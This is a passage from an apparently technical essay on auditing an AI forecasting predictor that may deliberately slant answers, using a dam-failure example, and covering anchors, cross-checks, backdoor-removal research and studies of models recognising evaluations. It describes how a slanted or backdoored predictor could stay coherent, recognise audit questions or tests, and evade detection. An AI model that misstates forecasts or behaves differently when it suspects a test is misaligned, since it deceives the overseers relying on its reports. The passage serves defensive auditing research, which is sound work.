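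Weak signs make the problem worse. An error in the overall rate shifts the estimate for the dam by the error divided by the difference between the two conditional rates. For the alarm, that difference is 0.55, so an error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by less than 0.02. If the alarm rate were 0.10 before failures and 0.05 otherwise, the same error would shift the estimate by 0.20, and the interval would run from 0 to 0.40 even if the auditor knew both conditional rates exactly.

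### Choosing the next anchor

The best anchor to add depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor has only the overall alarm rate and can add only one more anchor, the rate before failures gives an interval of 0 to 0.32, while the rate among sound dams gives 0.116 to 1. The first interval is much narrower, but it contains the slanted answer of 0.02, which the second excludes. The rate among sound dams is therefore more useful to an auditor looking for understated risk, while the rate before failures is more useful to an operator who needs proof that the risk is below some limit.

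Once all three anchors are in place, the auditor can recalculate the interval to see which measurement is most worth improving. Knowing the overall alarm rate exactly would reduce the interval's width from 0.245 to 0.134. Knowing the alarm rate before failures exactly would reduce it to 0.167, and knowing the rate for sound dams exactly would reduce it to 0.188.

Before any data exist, an auditor can compare candidate questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the target. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty by entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), written Ent(p) below. Entropy is 1 bit for an even chance and zero for a certainty. For the dam,

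value of the alarm question = Ent(P(H)) − P(B) · Ent(P(H given B)) − P(not-B) · Ent(P(H given not-B)).

The uncertainty about the dam is 0.722 bits, and learning whether there is an alarm would remove an average of 0.211 bits, or 29%. The weak alarm, with rates of 0.10 and 0.05, would remove less than 1%.

The auditor should be careful about using the predictor's probabilities for this comparison. With the slanted answers, the alarm question is worth only 0.031 bits, about a seventh of its real value, so a question about something else could take its place on the list. Expressing the value as a share of the total uncertainty largely fixes this, because the slanted answers then give 22%, not far from the 29% from honest answers.

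AI systems could suggest candidate questions, but *CruxBench* found that this is difficult for them. For each of 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, eight models each proposed an indicator, which was an event due to be settled within a 30-day window. The score was how far the market price moved when the indicator was settled. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average at 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007, and the other five models were not significantly better. The largest movement in each window, known only in hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits. No forecaster could reach that figure, since some of the largest movements were noise or complete surprises, but newer models may do better than those tested.

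Small differences in wording had large effects on an indicator's score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. An indicator for whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits. An indicator that also required charges scored 0.002, because the charges came four days after the arrests and the market had already reacted. The threshold for the dam's alarm needs the same care, because every dam will exceed one that is too low, and one that is too high may not be reached until the dam is already failing.

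### Short-run indicators for long-run forecasts

FRI has tried to find early indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a forecast that nobody can score for decades. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would greatly change their estimates. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast for 2100.

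McCaslin and colleagues compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among those due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, though still not very informative. The best interview question for 2030 asked whether AI systems in some country would do something like freeze many people's assets or keep them from voting. On average, it would remove 3.55% of a forecaster's uncertainty about 2100, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites and 29% for the dam's alarm. The figures come from very few people, some of whom made snap judgements, and the interviews took a lot of work.

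An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project looked for indicators that would settle a disagreement about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Participants expected one of the best indicators for 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap. The institute notes that a single question is unlikely to close much more when people disagree this strongly, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed.

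These indicators are not yet anchors, because their value depends on the forecasters' own conditional probabilities, and nobody has records of how often AI systems freeze people's assets in worlds that later suffer a catastrophe. The forecasts can still be useful for consistency checks. Since August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has collected public forecasts on the 2100 question, on four of the indicators, and on pairs of questions that combine the two. An auditor could give a predictor the same questions and apply the expected evidence check to its answers.

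### Acting on the worse end

Suppose the anchors put the dam's failure probability between 0.095 and 0.340, and the predictor answers 0.10. Both 0.10 and 0.30 are consistent with the anchors. The only reason to prefer 0.10 is that the predictor gave it, and the audit exists because the predictor may not be trustworthy. If a guardrail accepted any answer inside the interval, a slanted predictor could give the most convenient one. With a limit of 15%, for example, the plan would go ahead on an answer of 0.10, although the honest probability is 0.20. A guardrail that uses the top of the interval, 0.340, would block the plan whatever the predictor answered.

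Even the bottom of the interval is above the reservoir's actual limit of 5%, so the operator can reject the plan without deciding whom to believe.

This caution can also block safe plans. Suppose a safer dam has a 1% chance of failure and the same kind of alarm. Its overall alarm rate would be 0.0555, and with the same tolerances the interval would run from 0 to 0.118, so the guardrail would block a plan that is well within the limit. To bring the top of the interval below 5%, the auditor would have to measure the overall rate to within about 0.010 and the rate among sound dams to within about 0.007. That would take roughly 2,000 recently raised dams and 3,700 sound ones, probably more than any archive could supply. With anchors of this quality, it is much easier to show that a dam is dangerous than to confirm that one is safe.

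The rule also assumes that leaving the reservoir alone is safe. If a low reservoir could leave a city without water, the operator needs an interval for that risk too. Using the worse end of the first interval while ignoring the second would favour inaction.

### Events without precedent

The forecasts that most need checking often concern events that have never happened, for which records are scarce. Data can be scarce even for dams, which engineers have studied for generations. Verzobio et al. (2020), in *An elicitation process to quantify Bayesian networks*, note that analysts of dams and bridges often have to use expert judgement for conditional probabilities because they lack objective data. If the experts rely on the same predictor or the same incomplete data, their estimates will not be independent anchors.

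However, even when an event has never happened, there are records of the times it didn't. Suppose no dam of this design has ever failed, so the auditor knows nothing about the alarm rate before failures and must allow anything from 0 to 1. With the same tolerances on the other two anchors, the interval for the dam is 0.065 to 1. This still rules out 0.02 and lies entirely above the 5% limit. But without failures to study, the top of the interval stays at 1, so the auditor could never use these anchors to approve a plan.

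Breaking the forecast into steps may help set the upper end of the range. The auditor can use records from other dams to estimate the probabilities of the familiar steps, so that only the unfamiliar ones remain uncertain. If the estimated combined probability of the first four of five steps towards failure is at most 0.04, the probability of the whole chain can't be higher than that, even if the last step is certain once the others have happened.

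This stops working when people can't agree which cases are comparable. In FRI's discussions about AI, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both precedents are real, but they support very different forecasts, and historical records don't show which one applies. An auditor can calculate a separate interval for each precedent. If the predictor's answer falls within only one of them, the auditor at least knows which assumption the forecast depends on.

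## Whether the predictor can recognise the surrounding questions

Anchors are reliable however the predictor behaves, but most surrounding questions can't be checked against an anchor. For those, the auditor has to rely on the predictor's answers, which the predictor can also slant if it recognises which questions bear on the dam.

Cross-checking a predictor that misstates answers selectively therefore works only under two conditions. Each surrounding question must look ordinary, so that the predictor answers it honestly, as it does millions of others. The combined answers must also determine the target, or at least confine it to a narrow range. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A question about rain in Montreal looks ordinary but has no bearing on the dam. A rewording of the dam question determines the answer, but any predictor that can interpret it can also identify the dam.

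### Random questions that fix an answer

Some mathematical functions allow both. Suppose a program should multiply a whole number from 0 to 100 by 37, divide by 101 and return the remainder. For an input of 20 the right answer is 33, but the program returns 50. It answers correctly everywhere else. An auditor who doesn't know the multiplier can still recover the right answer, because the function is linear. That means f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), if sums above 100 are also replaced by their remainders, and so

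f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The auditor picks r at random, say 63, and asks about 83 and 63. The program returns 41 and 8, a difference of 33.

Neither question reveals the target by itself, because r is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, and so is 20 + r. The auditor has to ask the two questions in separate conversations, because together they reveal the target (83 − 63 = 20). If the program is wrong on a share ε of its inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2ε of the time, even if somebody placed the errors deliberately to protect one false answer.

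Computer scientists call this property random self-reducibility. It means that the answer to any particular question can be worked out from the answers to random ones. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used it to repair programs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that their procedure first tests whether a program is reliable enough to repair and then corrects its answers. The user can make the chance of failure as small as desired.

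*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the repair with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The program is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels. All three steps are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. That is worse than the program's original 85%, but each attempt uses a new u, so the user can repeat the calculation and take a majority vote. After 101 attempts, the vote is wrong only about 1% of the time, even for a sum that the program always gets wrong when asked directly.

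This version depends on the errors being scattered. Of the n² possible sums, only n have x as their first number. Someone protecting a false answer about x could corrupt all n of these, and the program would still be right on all but 1/n of its inputs. Every attempt would then go wrong at the first step. The formula f(x + r) − f(r) avoids this weakness because r hides the whole input.

### Removing a fault without finding it

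Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to machine-learning models with backdoors, which are planted faults that change a model's answers on chosen inputs. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its supplier has secretly arranged for it to clear everyone on a list of favoured people. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, there are planted faults for which provably no practical test can tell a model with the fault from one without it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore try to remove faults without detecting them, and compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

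The simplest method is for quantities that depend almost linearly on many measurements. It picks two inputs that lie on a straight line with the target, each of which, taken alone, is a typical random input. It asks the model about both and extends the line through the two answers to estimate the value at the target. It then repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the estimates. Adding a random input r to the target doesn't work here, because the sum may lie outside the range of real cases, where the model's accuracy is unknown.

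Suppose that the log-odds of a dam's failure depended linearly on measured features such as its height and leakage. Dam A is an ordinary dam, and dam B is a fifth of the way from A to the target in every feature. Then

log-odds of target = 5 × (log-odds of B) − 4 × (log-odds of A).

If the predictor answers 0.012 for A and 0.022 for B, the formula gives 0.21 for the target. The answers about two apparently safe dams therefore show that the 0.02 is false, even though neither question resembled the target question.

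But the formula also magnifies errors. If the predictor rounds its answer for B down to 0.020, the result for the target falls from 0.21 to 0.14. The magnification grows with the number of features, n. To guarantee a result within a given margin of the right one, the proof requires most of the model's answers to have errors no larger than that margin divided by 20n. With ten features, that is 1/200 of the margin. The number of questions doesn't grow with n, though, whereas training a new linear model would take more data as n increases.

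An attacker can still choose where the result lands within the permitted margin, and so can bias it slightly. A second method prevents this if any noise in the real-world data isn't adversarial. Its results are right on average for every target, so an attacker can't push them in a chosen direction. Its errors also grow somewhat more slowly with n.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for two other kinds of function. The first kind is close to a polynomial, in which measurements may be multiplied together. With n features and a polynomial of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants. For ten features and degree three, that is 729,000. The second kind is "Fourier-heavy" functions, in which a few strong patterns among yes-or-no inputs determine the answer. These include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. An attacker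 can't remove a strong pattern from the model without ruining its average accuracy, so the method takes the list of patterns from the suspect model. It then measures the strength of each pattern using fresh data with known answers, which serve the same purpose as anchors.

These methods require the model to be accurate on average, but they do not assume that it is honest. The user can check its average accuracy to within about one percentage point with on the order of 10,000 labelled examples. The methods also require the real-world quantity to have the right mathematical form, which the user mostly has to assume.

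Even then, the methods guarantee only that answers are accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not somebody tampered with the model. The answer for a particular target can still be wrong. If the dam is an exception to the general pattern, perhaps because of an unusual crack, the method will return the answer that the pattern implies for a dam without one. An honest predictor that accounted for the crack would then give a different answer from the method's, just as a slanted predictor might.

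Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their approach with randomized smoothing, a common defence against small malicious changes to an input. Smoothing asks the model about many slight variations of the target and combines the answers. This works if most of those answers are uncorrupted, but an attacker interested in one target can corrupt the answers to all its slight variations. These are such a small part of all possible inputs that the model's average accuracy barely changes. Rewordings of the dam question are slight variations of this kind, and a predictor could answer 0.02 to a thousand of them. The safer questions are far from the target, but they are useful only if some known rule connects them to it.

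### A fault in a random place

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when such a rule exists at all. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender, about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from an agreed class, and decides how often each input comes up.
2. Chance selects one input, the trigger.
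3. The attacker picks a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best strategy is a form of cross-checking. The defender predicts the answer on the input in question from the function's answers on other, randomly chosen inputs, then compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. Each prediction uses so few inputs that they probably include none of the other altered ones, and the defender repeats the process and takes a majority vote.

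How well this works depends on the flexibility of the class, which is measured by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules that predict failure for every dam above some height has VC dimension 1, because no such rule can predict that the lower of two dams will fail and the higher one will hold. The defender's chance of error is roughly the VC dimension times ε, up to a constant factor, and is at most one half, the error rate of guessing. For a class with dimension 10 and a fault that affects one input in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001), the product is 0.001. If the class is flexible enough to allow any pattern, the attacker could change the answer on the trigger alone, and the defender could not detect the change from the other answers.

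Limits on computing power make defence harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defence takes no longer than using the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any practical computation. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect every network. This is a worst-case result, however, and the networks that ordinary training produces may be easier to defend.

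The two papers differ over who chooses the target. In the game, the attacker controls the overall pattern of inputs, but the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger too, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume that the overall pattern arises naturally and the attacker picks the target. The dam fits their assumption better, because a predictor with a goal would misstate the forecasts that matter to that goal, not a random selection. Goldwasser and colleagues also use only the model's answers, whereas the defender in the game can inspect the function itself.

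### Disguising the dam

Forecasting has no formula as reliable as f(x + r) − f(r). No known equation gives a dam's chance of failure from the answers for other dams, so the auditor has to rely on disguising the questions instead.

The simplest disguise is to change only the dam's name, location and dates. The honest answer should then stay close to 0.20. But a predictor that has read widely could identify many dams from their height, age and foundation rock. For example, removing the name from a description of the Teton Dam would probably not hide which dam it was. New dates can also change the honest answer, because construction standards and inspection intervals vary over time.

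Removing more details makes the dam harder to recognise, but some of those details are evidence. The engineer's report of cracks in the foundation is probably the most distinctive document in the operator's files, but leaving it out of the disguised question lowers the honest answer from 0.20 to 0.02. The predictor can then give 0.02 both times, answering the disguised question honestly and the real one falsely. A better disguise would keep the cracks but describe them in new words, with slightly different measurements. This requires someone who can tell which details affect the risk and which only identify the dam.

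### Sister dams and past cases

The auditor can also ask about sister cases, which are other dams with similar designs, foundations and plans. Questions about real sister dams need no disguise, since they are what they appear to be. Invented dams give the auditor more control, but a predictor might notice that they don't exist.

Comparison with sister dams helps detect a slant that affects only the target. If the predictor favours every project that is waiting for approval, it will also understate the risk at each sister dam with a similar plan, and the answers will agree, hiding the slant. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing dams where nobody is waiting for a decision. Outcomes can also reveal a slant that affects all dams, as with the 50 seepage alarms at separate dams.

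Past cases also have known outcomes. The auditor can give the predictor the file on a dam as it stood in 1985, for example, just before the operator raised the reservoir, and withhold what happened next. The auditor can then compare the answers with the target and score them against the outcome. But the predictor may have learned the outcome in training. If it recalls that the dam failed, it may answer 0.99, which would reveal nothing about how it judges an open case. Using obscure dams reduces this risk, but their files are often thin. The predictor may also infer from an old file that nothing depends on its answer any longer.

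Among these options, the questions that are harder to recognise are also less relevant to the target, as the table shows for the dam. An honest answer to a surrounding question will differ from 0.20 because the cases differ, and the second column gives the range that contains it about two-thirds of the time. The check compares this answer with the target answer in log-odds, using a tolerance that makes an honest predictor fail 5% of the time. A predictor that recognises the connection slants both answers equally, so it fails no more often than an honest one. The ranges and recognition rates are invented.

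| Surrounding question | Usual honest answer | Chance of recognition | Slant caught if unrecognised | Slant caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording of the target | 0.17 to 0.23 | 99% | 100% | 6% |
| Same dam with names and dates altered | 0.14 to 0.27 | 60% | 100% | 43% |
| Sister dam of the same design | 0.08 to 0.40 | 20% | 81% | 65% |
| Past dam of a different design | 0.03 to 0.65 | 5% | 35% | 33% |

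The reworded question is the most closely related to the target, but it catches almost nothing because the predictor usually recognises it. The question about the past dam almost always gets an honest answer, but that answer is nearly as consistent with a target probability of 0.02 as with one of 0.20. The question about the sister dam does best here because it is fairly closely related to the target and is recognised less often than the rewording. With other recognition rates, a different question would do best.

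Asking about more dams helps only up to a point. Suppose the target and the other dams vary equally around a common average, and the predictor recognises none of the questions. With twenty sister dams instead of one, the chance of catching the slant rises from 81% to about 97%. With twenty past dams of different designs instead of one, it rises from 35% to 53%, and even an unlimited number would bring it only to 55%, because averaging over other dams doesn't remove the target's own peculiarities. To do better, the auditor would need to learn from a source other than the predictor why some dams are riskier than others, and adjust for it.

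An auditor with access to the predictor's records could search for questions about dams that users really asked. These are the most ordinary questions available, so they would need no disguise. But few would bear closely on this dam, so most would belong near the bottom of the table.

### How often models recognise a test

A predictor could also avoid detection by recognising the audit. It might answer 0.20 when a question looks like a test and 0.02 when the question comes from the reservoir's guardrail. The auditor can prevent this by checking the answer that the guardrail used, but then the surrounding questions must also look like real use.

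Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

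Even a score of 0.89 is far from perfect recognition. If a model's ratings for the two kinds of transcript followed bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.89 would mean spotting about 54% of tests while mistaking 5% of real conversations for tests, or 28% of tests while mistaking only 1%. With a score of 0.76, the model would spot 26% and 9% of tests at those same error rates.

Models may identify tests more often when asked to than when simply working on a task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured both rates in simulated cybersecurity tasks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.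 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models.

The share of cases in which a model states that it is being tested can also change during training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic's system card, which Li and colleagues cite in their benchmark paper.

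Models may recognise tests much more often than they say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activations of six open-weight models. In every model, a simple measurement at the best layer scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The internal measurement also predicted poorly which prompts would make a model mention a test. A difference in activations between tests and real use doesn't prove that the model uses that difference, but a model's failure to mention a test is only weak evidence that disguising the test worked.

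It does seem possible to disguise tests well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes test material that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But all these studies measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they recognise that a question about one dam bears on a forecast about another. A predictor can mistake a surrounding question for real use and still see its connection to the target, or recognise a question about a sister dam as a test and miss the connection.

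An auditor could measure the second kind of recognition by showing a model the disguised questions, mixed with unrelated ones, and asking which concern the dam. The predictor under suspicion might deliberately answer wrongly. A different model of similar ability would have less reason to do so, so the auditor could test that model instead and discard any disguised question it identifies correctly.

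## When agreement among answers is evidence of honesty

Suppose the auditor has disguised the related questions well, and the predictor's answers about the dam all agree. How strongly that agreement indicates honesty depends on how often a slanted predictor's answers would also agree.

### What a passed check is worth

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the predictor is slanted, divided by its probability if the predictor is honest. The auditor multiplies the odds of a slant by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose 5% of predictors are slanted (odds of 1 to 19), and honest and slanted predictors both pass the identity checks 90% of the time. The ratio for a pass is then 1, so the chance of a slant stays at 5%.

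Now suppose the auditor adds anchors, and slanted predictors pass only 10% of the time while honest ones still pass 90%. A pass divides the odds of a slant by 9, from 1 to 19 down to 1 to 171, so the chance of a slant falls to about 0.6%. A failure multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the chance to 32%. A predictor that fails is still probably honest, because honest predictors outnumber slanted ones by 19 to 1 and a tenth of the honest ones fail.

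The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has counted how many predictors are slanted. An auditor who starts at 50% would end at 10% after the same anchored pass.

Some slanted predictors misstate only the target and fail every identity check, while others have a coherent slant and pass as often as honest predictors do. If half are of each kind, slanted predictors pass 45% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of a slant from 5% to 2.6%. More identity checks can't reduce the 2.6%, because every slanted predictor that passes has a coherent slant.

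Passing the consistency check can even be slight evidence that a predictor is slanted. If honest predictors are noisy and pass 90% of the time, while slanted ones are less noisy and pass 99% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a predictor is slanted from 5% to 5.5%.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have debated a similar problem since 1946, when C. I. Lewis considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may deserve little trust alone, but Lewis argued that the most likely explanation for their agreement is that they are telling the truth. A witness could tell so many different false stories that several witnesses would rarely pick the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his argument at length.

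Suppose a leak has started in one of 100 sections of the dam's foundation, and each section is equally likely. Each inspector works independently, names the right section 10% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one inspector names section 40, the chance that the leak is there rises from 1% to 10%. If a second inspector also names it, the chance rises to 55%, and if a third does, it rises to 93%, even though each inspector is wrong 90% of the time.

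Lewis thought agreement among reports was evidence of their truth only if each report had some credibility to begin with. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* quotes a passage in which he contrasts memories, which have some presumption in their favour, with a novel or a daydream, whose parts may fit together perfectly without being evidence of anything. Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will establish that they are telling the truth, even if no report deserves any trust on its own.

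Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that BonJour's claim fails under the usual definitions. Let A be the event that the leak is in section 40, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that it is. The reports are independent given the facts if, once it is settled whether A is true, learning about one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Then

odds of A given both reports = odds of A × [P(E₁ given A) / P(E₁ given not-A)] × [P(E₂ given A) / P(E₂ given not-A)].

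A report with no credibility of its own is equally likely whether or not A is true, so its ratio in brackets is 1, and any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. If all the inspectors guess at random, the chance of a leak in section 40 stays at 1% even after three of them name it.

If there is some chance that a person isn't guessing, their report already has a little credibility. Anyone who sees three supposed guessers agree and suspects that they know something is assuming such a chance, so the suspicion doesn't contradict this claim. Michael Huemer published a similar argument in 1997 but later proposed a looser definition of independence. Under that definition, agreement among individually worthless reports can raise the probability that they are true, but doesn't have to.

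Independence matters as much as credibility. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* describes a second witness who asks the first what he will say and then repeats it. If two other inspectors copy the first one's answer, the chance of a leak in section 40 stays at 10%. For this reason, Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, treat sources that act in unison as a single source. Their strict definition of independence allows each report to depend only on the fact it concerns, not on other facts or reports.

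Reports that fit together better aren't always more believable, even when they are independent and partly credible. Philosophers in this debate call claims coherent to the degree that they support each other, which is different from fitting a single probability distribution. Bovens and Hartmann compare two pairs of claims, with each claim reported by its own source. They define a source's reliability as 1 − q/p, where p is the chance that it reports a claim if the claim is true, and q is the chance that it does so if the claim is false. The table gives each pair's starting probabilities and the probability that both claims are true once the sources have reported them.

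| | Both true at the start | One false | Both false | Both true after reports, reliability 0.50 | Both true after reports, reliability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Pair 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

Pair 1 is more probable than pair 2 when the sources are mediocre, but less probable when they are good. So whichever pair a measure of coherence ranks higher, the other is more probable at one of these levels of reliability. The two pairs started with different probabilities, but Bovens and Hartmann find the same reversal for two sets of three claims that both start at 0.05. An auditor therefore needs to know how reliable the predictor is before trusting one set of answers over another because its answers support each other better.

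The auditor may care more about whether the source is reliable than whether its answers are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson and Schubert showed in 2007 that, by some measures of coherence, greater coherence makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case. It also reports that Schubert proved in 2012 that this does not hold in general for any measure of coherence.

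### One predictor asked many times

Three answers from one predictor can share a slant, even if the noise differs between them, so they are not independent given the facts. If the honest probability for the dam is 0.20 and the first answer is 0.02, a second answer of 0.02 becomes much more likely, because the first suggests a slant.

Agreement still rules out some mistakes. Suppose the auditor starts with three possible explanations for an answer of 0.02, with made-up probabilities. The first, at 10%, is that the evidence supports 0.02 and the predictor always says so. The second, at 85%, is that the evidence supports 0.20 and the predictor is honest but mistakenly answers 0.02 one time in 20. The third, at 5%, is that the evidence supports 0.20 and the predictor is slanted and always answers 0.02. The table shows how these probabilities change as the auditor asks again in separate conversations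 and keeps getting 0.02.

| Answers of 0.02 | 0.02 is right | Honest slip | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| One | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Two | 66% | 1.4% | 33% |
| Three | 67% | 0.07% | 33% |

Repetition almost rules out a slip and makes both of the other explanations more probable, but the ratio between them stays at two to one. Repeated agreement is therefore good evidence that the answer is deliberate, or at least systematic, but it is no evidence about whether the answer is true.

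The same limit applies when the auditor averages many answers. Suppose that, in log-odds, slants vary between predictors with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.3. The share of the total variance that comes from slant is ρ = 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8. Averaging n answers from one predictor is then as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

answers from separate predictors with unrelated slants. For a hundred answers this is 1.247, and it can never exceed 1/ρ = 1.25. If the evidence supports 0.20, the average of a hundred answers from a randomly chosen predictor will still typically fall anywhere between 0.12 and 0.31.

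Asking a second predictor would therefore be more useful than asking the first one a hundred times, provided their biases have different causes. Two systems trained on the same incomplete records of dam failures would probably share a bias, so their agreement would be only slightly stronger evidence than one system's agreement with itself.

### Separate conversations

Asking again is useful only if the predictor can't see its earlier answer. A stateless language model keeps nothing between requests, so each answer depends only on its fixed weights, the text supplied with that request and any randomness in choosing words. In a chat, the model can refer to earlier answers because the software sends it the whole conversation each time, so starting a new conversation removes them. But many products store notes from past conversations or let the model search them, and an auditor has to turn these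 features off before treating two conversations as separate.

Asking questions in separate conversations prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, but it doesn't make the slants in those answers independent. The conversations share the same weights, and two copies of a model with the same goal can reach the same false answer without communicating.

Asking related questions in separate conversations makes it harder to stay coherent, mainly for a predictor that invents each false answer as it goes. Suppose such a predictor has answered 0.02 for the dam's failure, and the auditor asks about the seepage alarm in a new conversation. To stay coherent, it must recognise the connection, work out what it would have said about failure, and answer 0.061 instead of 0.16. If it can see its earlier answer, it only has to do the arithmetic. Seeing earlier answers also helps an honest predictor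 stay coherent, but it can hide random errors. If the predictor mistakenly gives 0.05 for failure, it can then give 0.95 for no failure, and the two answers will be consistent even though both are wrong.

To measure how much difference this makes, Filbry and colleagues built 30 scenarios from questions about politics, economics and technology in ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Ten scenarios tested each of three rules. Two rules were the negation and paraphrase identities. The third was that, in a series of six thresholds, a harder threshold must never get a higher probability than an easier one.

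The researchers gave these questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which reason before answering, and to Qwen2.5 32B, an older model without that ability. Each model had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1. In one version the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, and in the other they kept the earlier questions and answers in view.

When the questions were asked in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, violations fell sharply for all three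 models, to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one of 30 for Gemma.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists between conversations. If so, these models don't yet calculate every answer from one internal distribution. If they did, slanted answers would automatically be coherent with one another.

The count of violations overstates the problem somewhat because it includes any deviation, however small. Answers of 0.34 and 0.67 to complementary questions, which sum to 1.01, count the same as 0.35 and 0.88, which sum to 1.23. The researchers also used a setting that adds some randomness to each answer, which can cause small deviations. The samples are small too. With 30 scenarios, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%, so the gap between Gemini and Gemma means little. The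 drop from over half to a tenth or less is too large to be explained by the small samples.

Near-perfect agreement within one conversation gives an auditor only weak evidence of honesty, because nearly every predictor can produce it. The table shows this for a slanted predictor that invents each false answer separately, again assuming a 5% initial chance that the predictor is slanted. The pass rates are hypothetical, though those for honest predictors are roughly in line with these results.

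| How the auditor asks | Honest pass rate | Slanted pass rate | Chance of slant after a pass | Chance of slant after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 97% | 95% | 4.9% | 8% |
| Separate, no deviation allowed | 45% | 5% | 0.6% | 8% |
| Separate, with a tolerance for noise | 90% | 20% | 1.2% | 30% |

A pass is much more informative when the questions are asked in separate conversations. But if the check doesn't tolerate some disagreement among the answers, honest predictors fail more than half the time, so the auditor learns little from a failure. Matching the tolerance to the predictor's noise makes both passes and failures useful. If the slant were coherent, all these figures would stay close to 5%.

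A single conversation is more useful if the auditor asks about the target last. A predictor that has already given honest answers of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.16 about the alarm must answer 0.20 for failure or contradict its earlier answers. This works only if the predictor didn't anticipate the target question.

### Questions that suspects don't expect

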